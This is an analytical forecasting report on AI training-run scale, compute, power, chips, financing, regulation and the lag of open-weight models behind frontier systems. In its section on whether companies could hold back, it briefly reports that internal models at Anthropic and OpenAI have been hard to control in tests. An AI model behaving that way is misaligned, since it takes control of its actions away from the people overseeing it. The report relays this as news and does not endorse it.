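A larger model can store more facts. Li found that, among models of the same size, newer ones stored no more obscure facts than older ones, though they were much better at reasoning. Benjamin and Lawrence tried to overturn this result in several ways, but it held each time. Developers have learned to get more reasoning out of each parameter but not more factual knowledge. Storing facts matters less for a model that can search the web, but searching takes time, and a model needs enough stored knowledge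 to search for the right thing.

It is harder to say how much size adds to general ability. Claude Mythos Preview was the first good test, because it seems to have combined a much larger model with the reinforcement learning that GPT-4.5 lacked. Leaked information placed it in a new tier of models larger than Opus. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview about 161 in April. Anthropic's scores had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, so an eight-point gain would normally have taken about six months.

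Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up depended heavily on this one model. They put progress at 1.9 times its earlier pace if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times if it began with Opus 4.6, less than three months later.

Todd warned at the time against reading too much into a single data point. He thought the jump was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not keep repeating. Anthropic had also been behind on the index and might have caught up. Outsiders converted the Mythos score to Epoch AI's scale and found that it was about on the industry's trend.

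That conversion is weaker evidence than it sounds. hugobowne's notes on the model's system card, *Epoch AI*, explain that Anthropic's index relies on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones. One of Todd's readers also pointed out that the converted score came from Anthropic's own data, so it wasn't a second measurement of the model.

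The next Claude model, Opus 4.7, supports the idea that size mattered. Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview, and it scored about what the old trend predicted. If the jump had come only from better methods that work equally well at any size, Opus 4.7 should have gained from them too. But Anthropic may have started training it too early to use them.

When Anthropic credited human research for the jump, it was ruling out help from AI. The jump could still have come from a larger training run, because learning how to train a much larger model would also count as human research.

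GPT-4.5 was trained with about 3 to 13 times as much compute as GPT-4o and scored nine points higher on Epoch AI's index, which gives a rough idea of what more compute can do. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute Opus 4.6 took, but if it used a similar amount and Mythos Preview used 10²⁷ FLOP, the increase was about sevenfold, which could plausibly explain most of an eight-point jump.

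Later evidence on whether Mythos was a one-off is mixed. Todd suggested watching whether it could complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time. In September, the best models could still only complete tasks of about three hours at that rate, so by this measure the jump was smaller than it appeared on Anthropic's index. But the faster trend on the index continued in the unreleased models that METR studied. A one-off increase in compute is therefore unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, though a large training run could still have caused much of the jump with Mythos.

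Astra, OpenAI's largest run, is a second test. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives it a score of 166 on the public index, the highest at the time, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The top score had been 162 in June, and at the recent rate of 14 points a year it would have reached about 165.5 by September. Astra therefore kept progress on trend but didn't clearly speed it up. It may be that size adds little, or that the easy gains from reinforcement learning have run out and companies now need larger runs to keep up the pace.

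Astra seems to get more done with less work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also writes out less reasoning on many tasks. One would expect this from a model with stronger pretraining, which can do more in each step. But OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so the improvement can't all be attributed to size.

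Astra's lead is also uneven. It set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Since nobody knows whether Fable 5.1 is smaller than Astra, this doesn't show that a smaller model can beat a larger one. Developers also tend to improve their methods before they pay for a very large run. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said in 2025 that a company wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits the compute. Larger models therefore tend to use better methods too, and only the companies have the experiments that could separate the effects of size and method.

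## How large could training runs become by 2030, and what could stop them?

The largest training run could reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, which is 50 to 130 times the estimates of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. Power, chips and data will probably be sufficient for this. Funding is less certain, because the computing cluster would cost several hundred billion dollars. Companies or governments could also choose to stop scaling up sooner.

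Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gave a figure of 10²⁹, based on the trend in training compute. The 2024 study estimated what each limit would allow:

| Limit | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28–2e30 |
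| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Delays between chips | – | 3e30–1e32 |

An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last row reflects the time signals take to travel between chips. Each update to a model has to wait for the one before, so beyond a certain point adding chips no longer makes a run faster. That limit is too high to matter before 2030. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips.

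Growth has kept up with the 2024 projection so far. Epoch AI compared the 2030 run with Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. Growing fourfold a year, the largest run would reach about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026, which is the low end of the range for Astra. If the largest run now grows tenfold every two years, the cut-off for a very large run, it will reach between 1.1 × 10²⁹ and 3.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's projections therefore allow for some slowdown from the fivefold yearly growth since 2020.

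### Electric power

To estimate the power for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, Epoch AI scaled up from Llama 3.1. Meta used 16,000 H100s, which need about 27 megawatts (MW) with cooling and other equipment included. The 2030 run would take 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Each megawatt would then do 24 times as much training:

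27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5,600 MW

That is about 6 gigawatts (GW), a little less than the capacity of the largest power plant in the United States. *AI in 2030* gives a higher figure, about 10 GW, because this time Epoch AI extrapolated from power use, which had been growing 2.1-fold a year.

No single site is close to that yet. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle first, at 1,037 MW in November. SpaceX's Colossus 2 follows at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 MW. Another Epoch AI page puts Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 MW. About one in five of these estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order is uncertain.

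The record for electrical power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI found in June that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The difference matches the improvement in AI hardware's energy efficiency, which is about 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

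Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI tracks, should reach 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3.6 GW by then. Either growth is about to slow or a company will soon start building a larger site, which is still possible because the biggest sites take less than two years to build. Even at 2.3 GW, Fairwater would be within the range of 2 to 5 GW that Epoch AI expected for single sites in 2030, two years early.

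Individual projects do fall behind schedule. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. By June 2026 it expected 1.1 million in July, and it now expects the project to be completed in 2027.

Even so, a single site could soon do a much larger run than Astra's. Meta's Hyperion should have the power of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. With 8-bit numbers and 40% of top speed, a 90-day run there would give:

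3.7 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is 11 to 30 times the estimates for Astra, though Meta would have to use the whole site for one run.

### Training one model at several sites

A company can draw the power for a training run from several places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how it could train one model across 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, with 10 GW in total. The sites would use spare capacity at existing gas power plants, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would link them in a ring.

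With data parallelism, every site would keep a copy of the model. For each update, the company would divide a batch of training data among the sites, and each site would calculate how its share should change the parameters. The sites would then combine their results and make the same change to every copy.

Epoch AI's example is a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. The run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 100 days. Beyond a certain size, larger batches improve the model little more per update, and Epoch AI put the useful maximum at 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, the run would need 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds.

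Signals would take 24 milliseconds to go round the ring. Sending the changes to 72 trillion parameters would take longer, even over connections with 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. The whole exchange would take about 220 milliseconds, less than 5% of the time between updates. If all the chips sat idle during each exchange, the run would last at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

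The practical drawbacks are larger than the loss of speed. More links mean more failures, and a company would need permits in many states. A future training method might also require much more communication between chips, which would favour a single site. But electricity companies often prefer several smaller customers to one very large one, and requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over four and a half years. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites as large as they can and spread runs widely only above about 10 GW.

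Companies already do this over shorter distances. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Google's groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus as part of a trend towards training at more than one site. Reinforcement learning makes training across sites easier, because much of the computation goes into generating attempts at tasks, which each site can do separately. A shortage of power at any one site is therefore unlikely to stop growth before 2030.

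### Chips

In 2024, AI chip production was limited mainly by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which delivers data fast enough to keep the processor running, and of advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Even so, Epoch AI expected that a single training run in 2030 could use the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The world's stock tripled that year. *AI in 2030* assumes slower growth of 2.3-fold a year, which would still bring the stock to about 1.3 billion by the end of 2030. A leading training run uses about 2.5% of the stock while it lasts. In 2030, that share would be 32 million H100 equivalents, which could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 90 days. On these assumptions,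 training runs could reach that size without faster growth in chip production.

However, the leading developers have been growing faster than the chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year while the world's tripled. If two companies start with a combined 20% and both grow fourfold a year while the world's total triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. From then on they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. If Google, Meta and SpaceX also want a larger share, that point will come sooner.

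### Run length

A developer can also make a training run larger by using the same chips for longer. The leading runs have become about 40% longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

Very long runs are wasteful because methods and chips keep improving. A company that starts later can use better ones and may finish on the same day with a better model. In a simple version of this calculation:

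longest sensible run in months = 12 ÷ ln(yearly gain from methods and chips)

Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, for a combined gain of 4.05-fold a year. Under those assumptions, the limit on the length of a training run is 8.6 months, and the trend toward longer runs would reach it around May 2027.

Developers seem to keep their runs well below that limit. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that leading runs had settled at around two months, and Infobae gives 90 to 120 days for Astra. Faster research would lower the limit. If methods improved 25-fold a year, as in the earlier example in which the pace at Anthropic doubled, no run should last more than about three and a half months. Further growth would then have to come almost entirely from more or better chips.

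### Training data

Epoch AI's 2024 range for data is very wide because nobody knows how much of the world's data is good enough to train on. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text. Images, video and audio might triple the supply, and developers can train on the same data several times. *AI in 2030* warns that developers could use up all public human-written text before 2030, and possibly before 2027.

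Developers can also train on data that models generate. OpenAI's models were producing around 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year. For R1, DeepSeek generated trillions of tokens for reinforcement learning from only tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems. This works best where a computer can check the answers.

A shortage of data would probably make models larger without stopping the training runs. Suppose a developer has 200 trillion tokens of good data but enough compute to use 800 trillion. It could train on its data twice and make the model twice as large as it would otherwise choose. Training would take the same amount of compute, but the finished model would need twice as much compute to produce each token.

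### How large a model can companies serve?

A model too large to run fast enough is of little use to customers, however much compute a company has for training. One projection of model sizes up to 2031 starts from this problem. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. A model that doesn't fit in one group of closely linked chips has to be split across several groups, and each token has to pass through them in turn.

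The projection assumes that half the memory holds parameters and the other half holds the stored results of users' conversations. The time for one pass is then:

time per pass = (number of groups + 1) × time to read a full memory ÷ 2

The target is 80 tokens a second. If each pass through the model produces three tokens, which recent techniques make possible, it can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. An Nvidia GB200 rack takes 24 milliseconds to read its full memory. A pass takes 36 milliseconds across two racks, but 48 across three, which is too slow. Each rack has about 14 terabytes of memory. At four bits per parameter, half of that holds 14 trillion parameters, so two racks can serve a model of up to about 28 trillion parameters at this speed.

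In 2024 this limit mattered a great deal. The largest runs had enough compute for a model of about 4 trillion parameters, but the servers of the time could run only about 1.3 trillion at this speed. That gives another reason why the leading models stayed small after GPT-4. Newer hardware has far more memory and reads it faster, so the limit rises quickly:

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Most parameters that hardware can serve | Projected total parameters | Projected active parameters |
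|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3e27 | 20–28 trillion | 10 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2027 | 6e27 | 83 trillion | 30 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| 2028 | 2e28 | 442 trillion | 240 trillion | 7.9 trillion |
| 2029 | 8e28 | 1.7 quadrillion | 650 trillion | 22 trillion |
| 2030 | 1e29 | 2.9 quadrillion | 790 trillion | 26 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2e29 | At least 2.9 quadrillion | 1.4 quadrillion | 48 trillion |

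Training compute limits the size of the model in every row, since the hardware could serve a larger one. The compute figures assume that a leading company has 10 GW of capacity in late 2027 and 40 GW in 2030, and uses up to about a third of that capacity for pretraining.

The jump from 10 trillion to 240 trillion parameters in two years depends heavily on two other assumptions. One is that the share of parameters a model uses for each token falls from one in eight to one in 30. The other is that developers have only 200 trillion tokens of unique data. In 2028 they would ideally train on 900 trillion tokens, so they would repeat their data about twice and make the model about twice as large. If models still used one in eight parameters, the same method would give about 75 trillion parameters. If they used one in 30 but data were unlimited, it would give about 110 trillion.

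One reader of the projection objected that, under a newer formula, the best amount of data per parameter rises with compute, so models should be smaller and train on more data. The projection's author replied that the formula was based on experiments of at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, millions of times less than the projected runs. The same reader noted that nobody outside the companies knows how much data they have, and that it could be a lot if they use video and their customers' code. Another reader had heard that Nvidia's next large racks, which the 240-trillion model would need, were late. Companies might also get around the memory limit by spreading a model's experts over many groups of chips, though this could make the model slower or more expensive to run.

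The starting point of 10 trillion parameters may also be too high, since Li's central estimates for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were less than half that. If companies keep choosing model sizes that far below the projection, the 2028 model would have around 100 trillion parameters.

Price gives companies a reason to do so. The 240-trillion model would have six times as many active parameters as the 2026 one. Cheaper computation would offset part of the increase, but the model might still cost $33 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Claude Mythos 5.

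### Money

A 10 GW cluster would probably cost more than the roughly $200 billion that Epoch AI estimated in 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that one gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Anthropic's recent deals suggest a similar figure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies $34.5 billion of debt for just over 1 GW of Google's chips and $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW of data centres. Together, these come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, or $450 billion for 10 GW.

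A company would spend only part of that on any one model. If the cluster lasted five years, a 100-day run would use about 5% of its life, worth $25 billion. The company could use the chips for research and to serve customers the rest of the time, but it would still have to raise the full amount before the run began.

Spending has grown fast enough so far. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made capital investments of $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their 2026 plans at $720 billion to $740 billion. Microsoft recently cut its figure by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine large cloud companies, including four Chinese ones, will invest $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed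 USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

Companies increasingly have to borrow to fund their capital spending. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found that five technology companies spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. In a November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029.

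Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme, yet lenders provided nearly all of that amount, partly because larger companies shared the risk. Broadcom agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Investors charged 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backed and 8.5% on the part it did not back.

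This is good evidence that an AI company can borrow far more than it earns, but the guarantees come from companies that depend on the same boom. Google's parent was one of the four that spent more than their operations brought in. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic would find it harder to pay just as its guarantors came under pressure. The Information describes money as already the main bottleneck, but it was introducing a discussion with executives of smaller cloud companies, which may find it harder to borrow than Google or Microsoft.

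Money becomes a much tighter limit once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that for their computing power to keep growing fourfold a year, the whole industry would then have to more than double its spending every year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of today's world economy. Investors would pay for that only if AI were already raising economic growth dramatically. Without that growth, the largest runs could keep growing until about the end of the decade, but at less than fourfold a year.

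### How much would slower growth delay automation?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay longer time horizons. They assumed that AI improves through more training compute and better methods, and that researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at steady rates for years. From this they derived a simple rule:

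future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too. Under this rule, OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, would delay AI that can do one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be longer, at seven years, because more of the progress towards that harder milestone would come after the slowdown.

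To test part of the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute, with some levelling off among the largest models. If that levelling off is real, one-week tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two. Adding human researchers to the calculation makes little difference, as halving compute growth would then slow horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

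The rule hasn't held up well over the past year. OpenAI's research compute and time horizons had been growing at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. Horizons have since been doubling about every four months, or eightfold a year, so by the rule compute should have grown about eightfold a year. OpenAI's compute grew only about fourfold in 2025, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026. METR also found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic.

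Whitfill and colleagues did not account for AI speeding up research, and they knew their theory would fail if the speedup were large enough. But if Tadepalli is right that experiments account for about half of Anthropic's acceleration, compute still matters a great deal.

Faster progress also shortens the delay, because AI gets further before compute growth slows. The table starts from an 80% horizon of three hours in April 2026 and assumes that horizons grow half as fast from January 2028.

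| 80% horizon | Doubling every 197 days | With slowdown | Doubling every 131 days | With slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | May 2029 | October 2030 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| One working year | April 2031 | August 2034 | August 2029 | April 2031 |
| Three working years | March 2032 | May 2036 | March 2030 | May 2032 |

At the faster pace, a slowdown would delay AI's ability to do one-month tasks by about four months and three-year tasks by just over two years. The growth of compute is one of the most important things to get right in a forecast that puts automated AI research in the 2030s, but a slowdown that begins in 2028 matters little to a forecast that puts it in 2027.

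### Could companies or governments hold back?

A company with the chips and money for a larger run might still decide against it. It might also train the model but keep it private, which may not slow AI development much because the model can still do research inside the company.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The letter does not ask for an immediate pause.

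In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further and proposed a law that would require the leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The law would allow the government to block risky training runs. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

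The waiting period would slow the feedback between AI and AI research without limiting the size of a run. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months and needs each model's help to begin the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months and slow progress by a quarter to a third. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

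Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what else they would restrict:

| Proposal | Main restriction | Could a company still train a larger model? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model to build the next | Yes |
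| Amodei's power to block runs | Training | Not if the government blocked the run |
| Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards, but the regulator could block dangerous models | Probably, in most cases |
| Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Release without approval | Yes, if it kept the model internal |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | How fast abilities grow, if the government requires it | Only within the limit |

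The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting AI progress itself, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, later than the AI Futures Project expects AI to outdo the best human AI researchers.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that large companies seek rules that hurt smaller competitors more than themselves. It has some force against testing and paperwork requirements, which a large company can easily afford. It is weaker against a power to block the riskiest training runs, which would mostly affect the leading companies and could give their competitors time to catch up. Trump has said he opposes "any form of robust regulation", and that any safeguards must not leave the United States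 far behind China.

Others doubt that the companies will restrain themselves. A November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point out that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

A limit on large training runs would be easier to enforce than most rules about software, because a government could find the biggest data centres from satellite images and building permits, as Epoch AI does. But the limit would work less well if progress came mainly from better methods, which inspectors can't see from outside.

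AI companies may limit releases before they limit training. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far stronger than their public ones, and that these internal models have been hard to control in tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training altogether. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases.

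If the companies keep their best models to themselves, forecasters who rely on public models will underestimate what AI can do, and employers will have to automate with weaker systems. Larger training runs would also become harder to finance. Lenders financed Anthropic's data centres because they expected its revenue to keep growing, and a model withheld from customers brings in revenue only if it helps the company build something it can sell.

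## How quickly do other developers catch up with the largest models?

Other developers usually match the best models on sale within about three to seven months, depending on the test, and often with far less training compute. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the gap has stayed near that size for a year.

### How much compute do the followers use?

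Grok 4 had the largest known training run at the start of 2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Medium-large models therefore used between 5 × 10²⁴ and 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table gives Epoch AI's compute estimates and index scores for six models from that period.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 100% | 147 |
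| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6e25 | 13% | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5e25 | 3% | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2e24 | 0.8% | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4e24 | 0.9% | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8e24 | 1.2% | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came out about six months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with an 86th of the compute. That comparison overstates how well other developers have caught up, because Grok 4 performed unusually poorly for its compute. Compared with GPT-5, which is a fairer standard, Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the compute and scored two points lower.

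Ordinary progress in methods can't explain even an elevenfold saving. If methods improve threefold a year, half a year of progress makes training only 1.7 times as efficient. Distillation from stronger models and heavy use of reinforcement learning may account for some of the rest. The estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are also speculative.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fall just below the medium-large range, and Kimi K2.5 is just inside it. Since GPT-6 Astra came out, the bottom of the range has risen to between 8 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer has to keep training larger models to stay in it.

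### How many models will pass a given threshold?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the number of models above several levels of training compute. They expected the total computing power used for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They assumed that the largest run each year would take between 5% and 50% of that training compute, and that smaller models would share the compute in roughly the proportions of 2017 to 2023.

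The table shows their median results, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first two columns of counts are running totals, while the last covers only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models within a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
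| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number above a fixed threshold grows faster every year because of how developers divide their compute. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run took about 90% of the compute, and models between a tenth and a hundredth of its size took about 9%. But a model a tenth as large also needs only a tenth as much compute, so each tenfold range of sizes contains a similar number of models. In this projection, that number is about 15 a year:

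new models a year ≈ 15 × log₁₀(largest run ÷ threshold)

If the largest run is 10²⁷ FLOP, about 30 new models a year exceed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 15 for each factor of ten between the two. Each time the largest run grows fourfold, the yearly number of new models above that threshold rises by nine, and models from earlier years still count towards the total. If the threshold is instead set at a tenth of the largest run, about 15 new models a year exceed it, however large the runs become. By the same formula, developers would release about 23 medium-large models a year.

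The European Union's AI Act sets a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, which was a fifth of the largest run in 2023 and is now around a hundredth. Regulators can raise the threshold or prepare to supervise many more models. A threshold set relative to the largest run would keep their workload steady, but it would release a model from the rules whenever someone trained a much bigger one, even if the first model was still as dangerous. Developers would also struggle to know whether the rules covered them, because their rivals keep the size of their runs secret.

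A month later, Epoch AI made a separate projection, with a central estimate of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 80 by the start of 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24 and 47. Epoch calculated the compute used in the largest training run from investment, the computing power each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assumed that the number of notable models would grow by 18% a year, and drew each one's compute from the historical spread of how far models fall below the largest run.

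Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528 such models. The high figure looks unrealistic because training that many models would take about 700 GW of power, while forecasts for all AI use worldwide in 2030 centre on about 100 GW.

The projections are now hard to check because Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP stops in mid-2025, at 33. Kumar and Manning's method gave 23 such models at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had counted. By April 2025 the count was about 30, on course for the median projection of 45 by the end of the year.

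Public estimates put only about half a dozen models above 10²⁶ FLOP: GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4, Claude Mythos Preview and Astra. That is half the low end of the range Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2026. Secrecy could easily explain the shortfall, because nobody has published estimates for most of this year's closed models. Their forecast of two models above 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026 looks more accurate, since Astra and Mythos Preview may both have reached that level.

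### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models show how quickly ability spreads, because anyone with the hardware can use them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the release of each model's weights and the first day a closed model with at least the same score was available. The scores come from the Progress Index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

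| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, but The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) dates the model's launch to 23 October, 12 days before the weights were published. Measured to the launch, Moonshot was only about 52 days behind Anthropic.

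By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in 29 days. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the index with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, has 323, which puts it about three months behind the best Chinese one.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Its test is lenient because, to allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculates them from many random samples of the results and counts an open-weight model as level if it wins in at least 5% of those samples. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average score difference of eight points also suggests a longer lag, since the top score takes almost seven months to rise that far.

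All these figures compare publicly released models. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger internal models, so the real gap between the leading developers and everyone else is larger.

### Why does the lag depend on the test?

Other tests put the lag at two to seven months. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, calculated 4.4 months from METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test in which models work out from photographs how to assemble furniture. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a version of Epoch AI's index built for that field. The UK AI Security Institute found a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months, down from a previous range of six to ten, according to The Decoder's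 *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

One reason for the spread is that developers can train for well-known tests. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Artificial Analysis has rebuilt its main Intelligence Index so that developers can't train on most of the questions, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on that index.

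The lag also varies with the kind of work. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Astra on a test of financial research. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, came third on SWE-bench Verified but only tenth on an index of more practical tasks for AI agents, according to ITmedia's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. A developer can catch up on coding problems with clear answers while still being well behind on longer, messier jobs.

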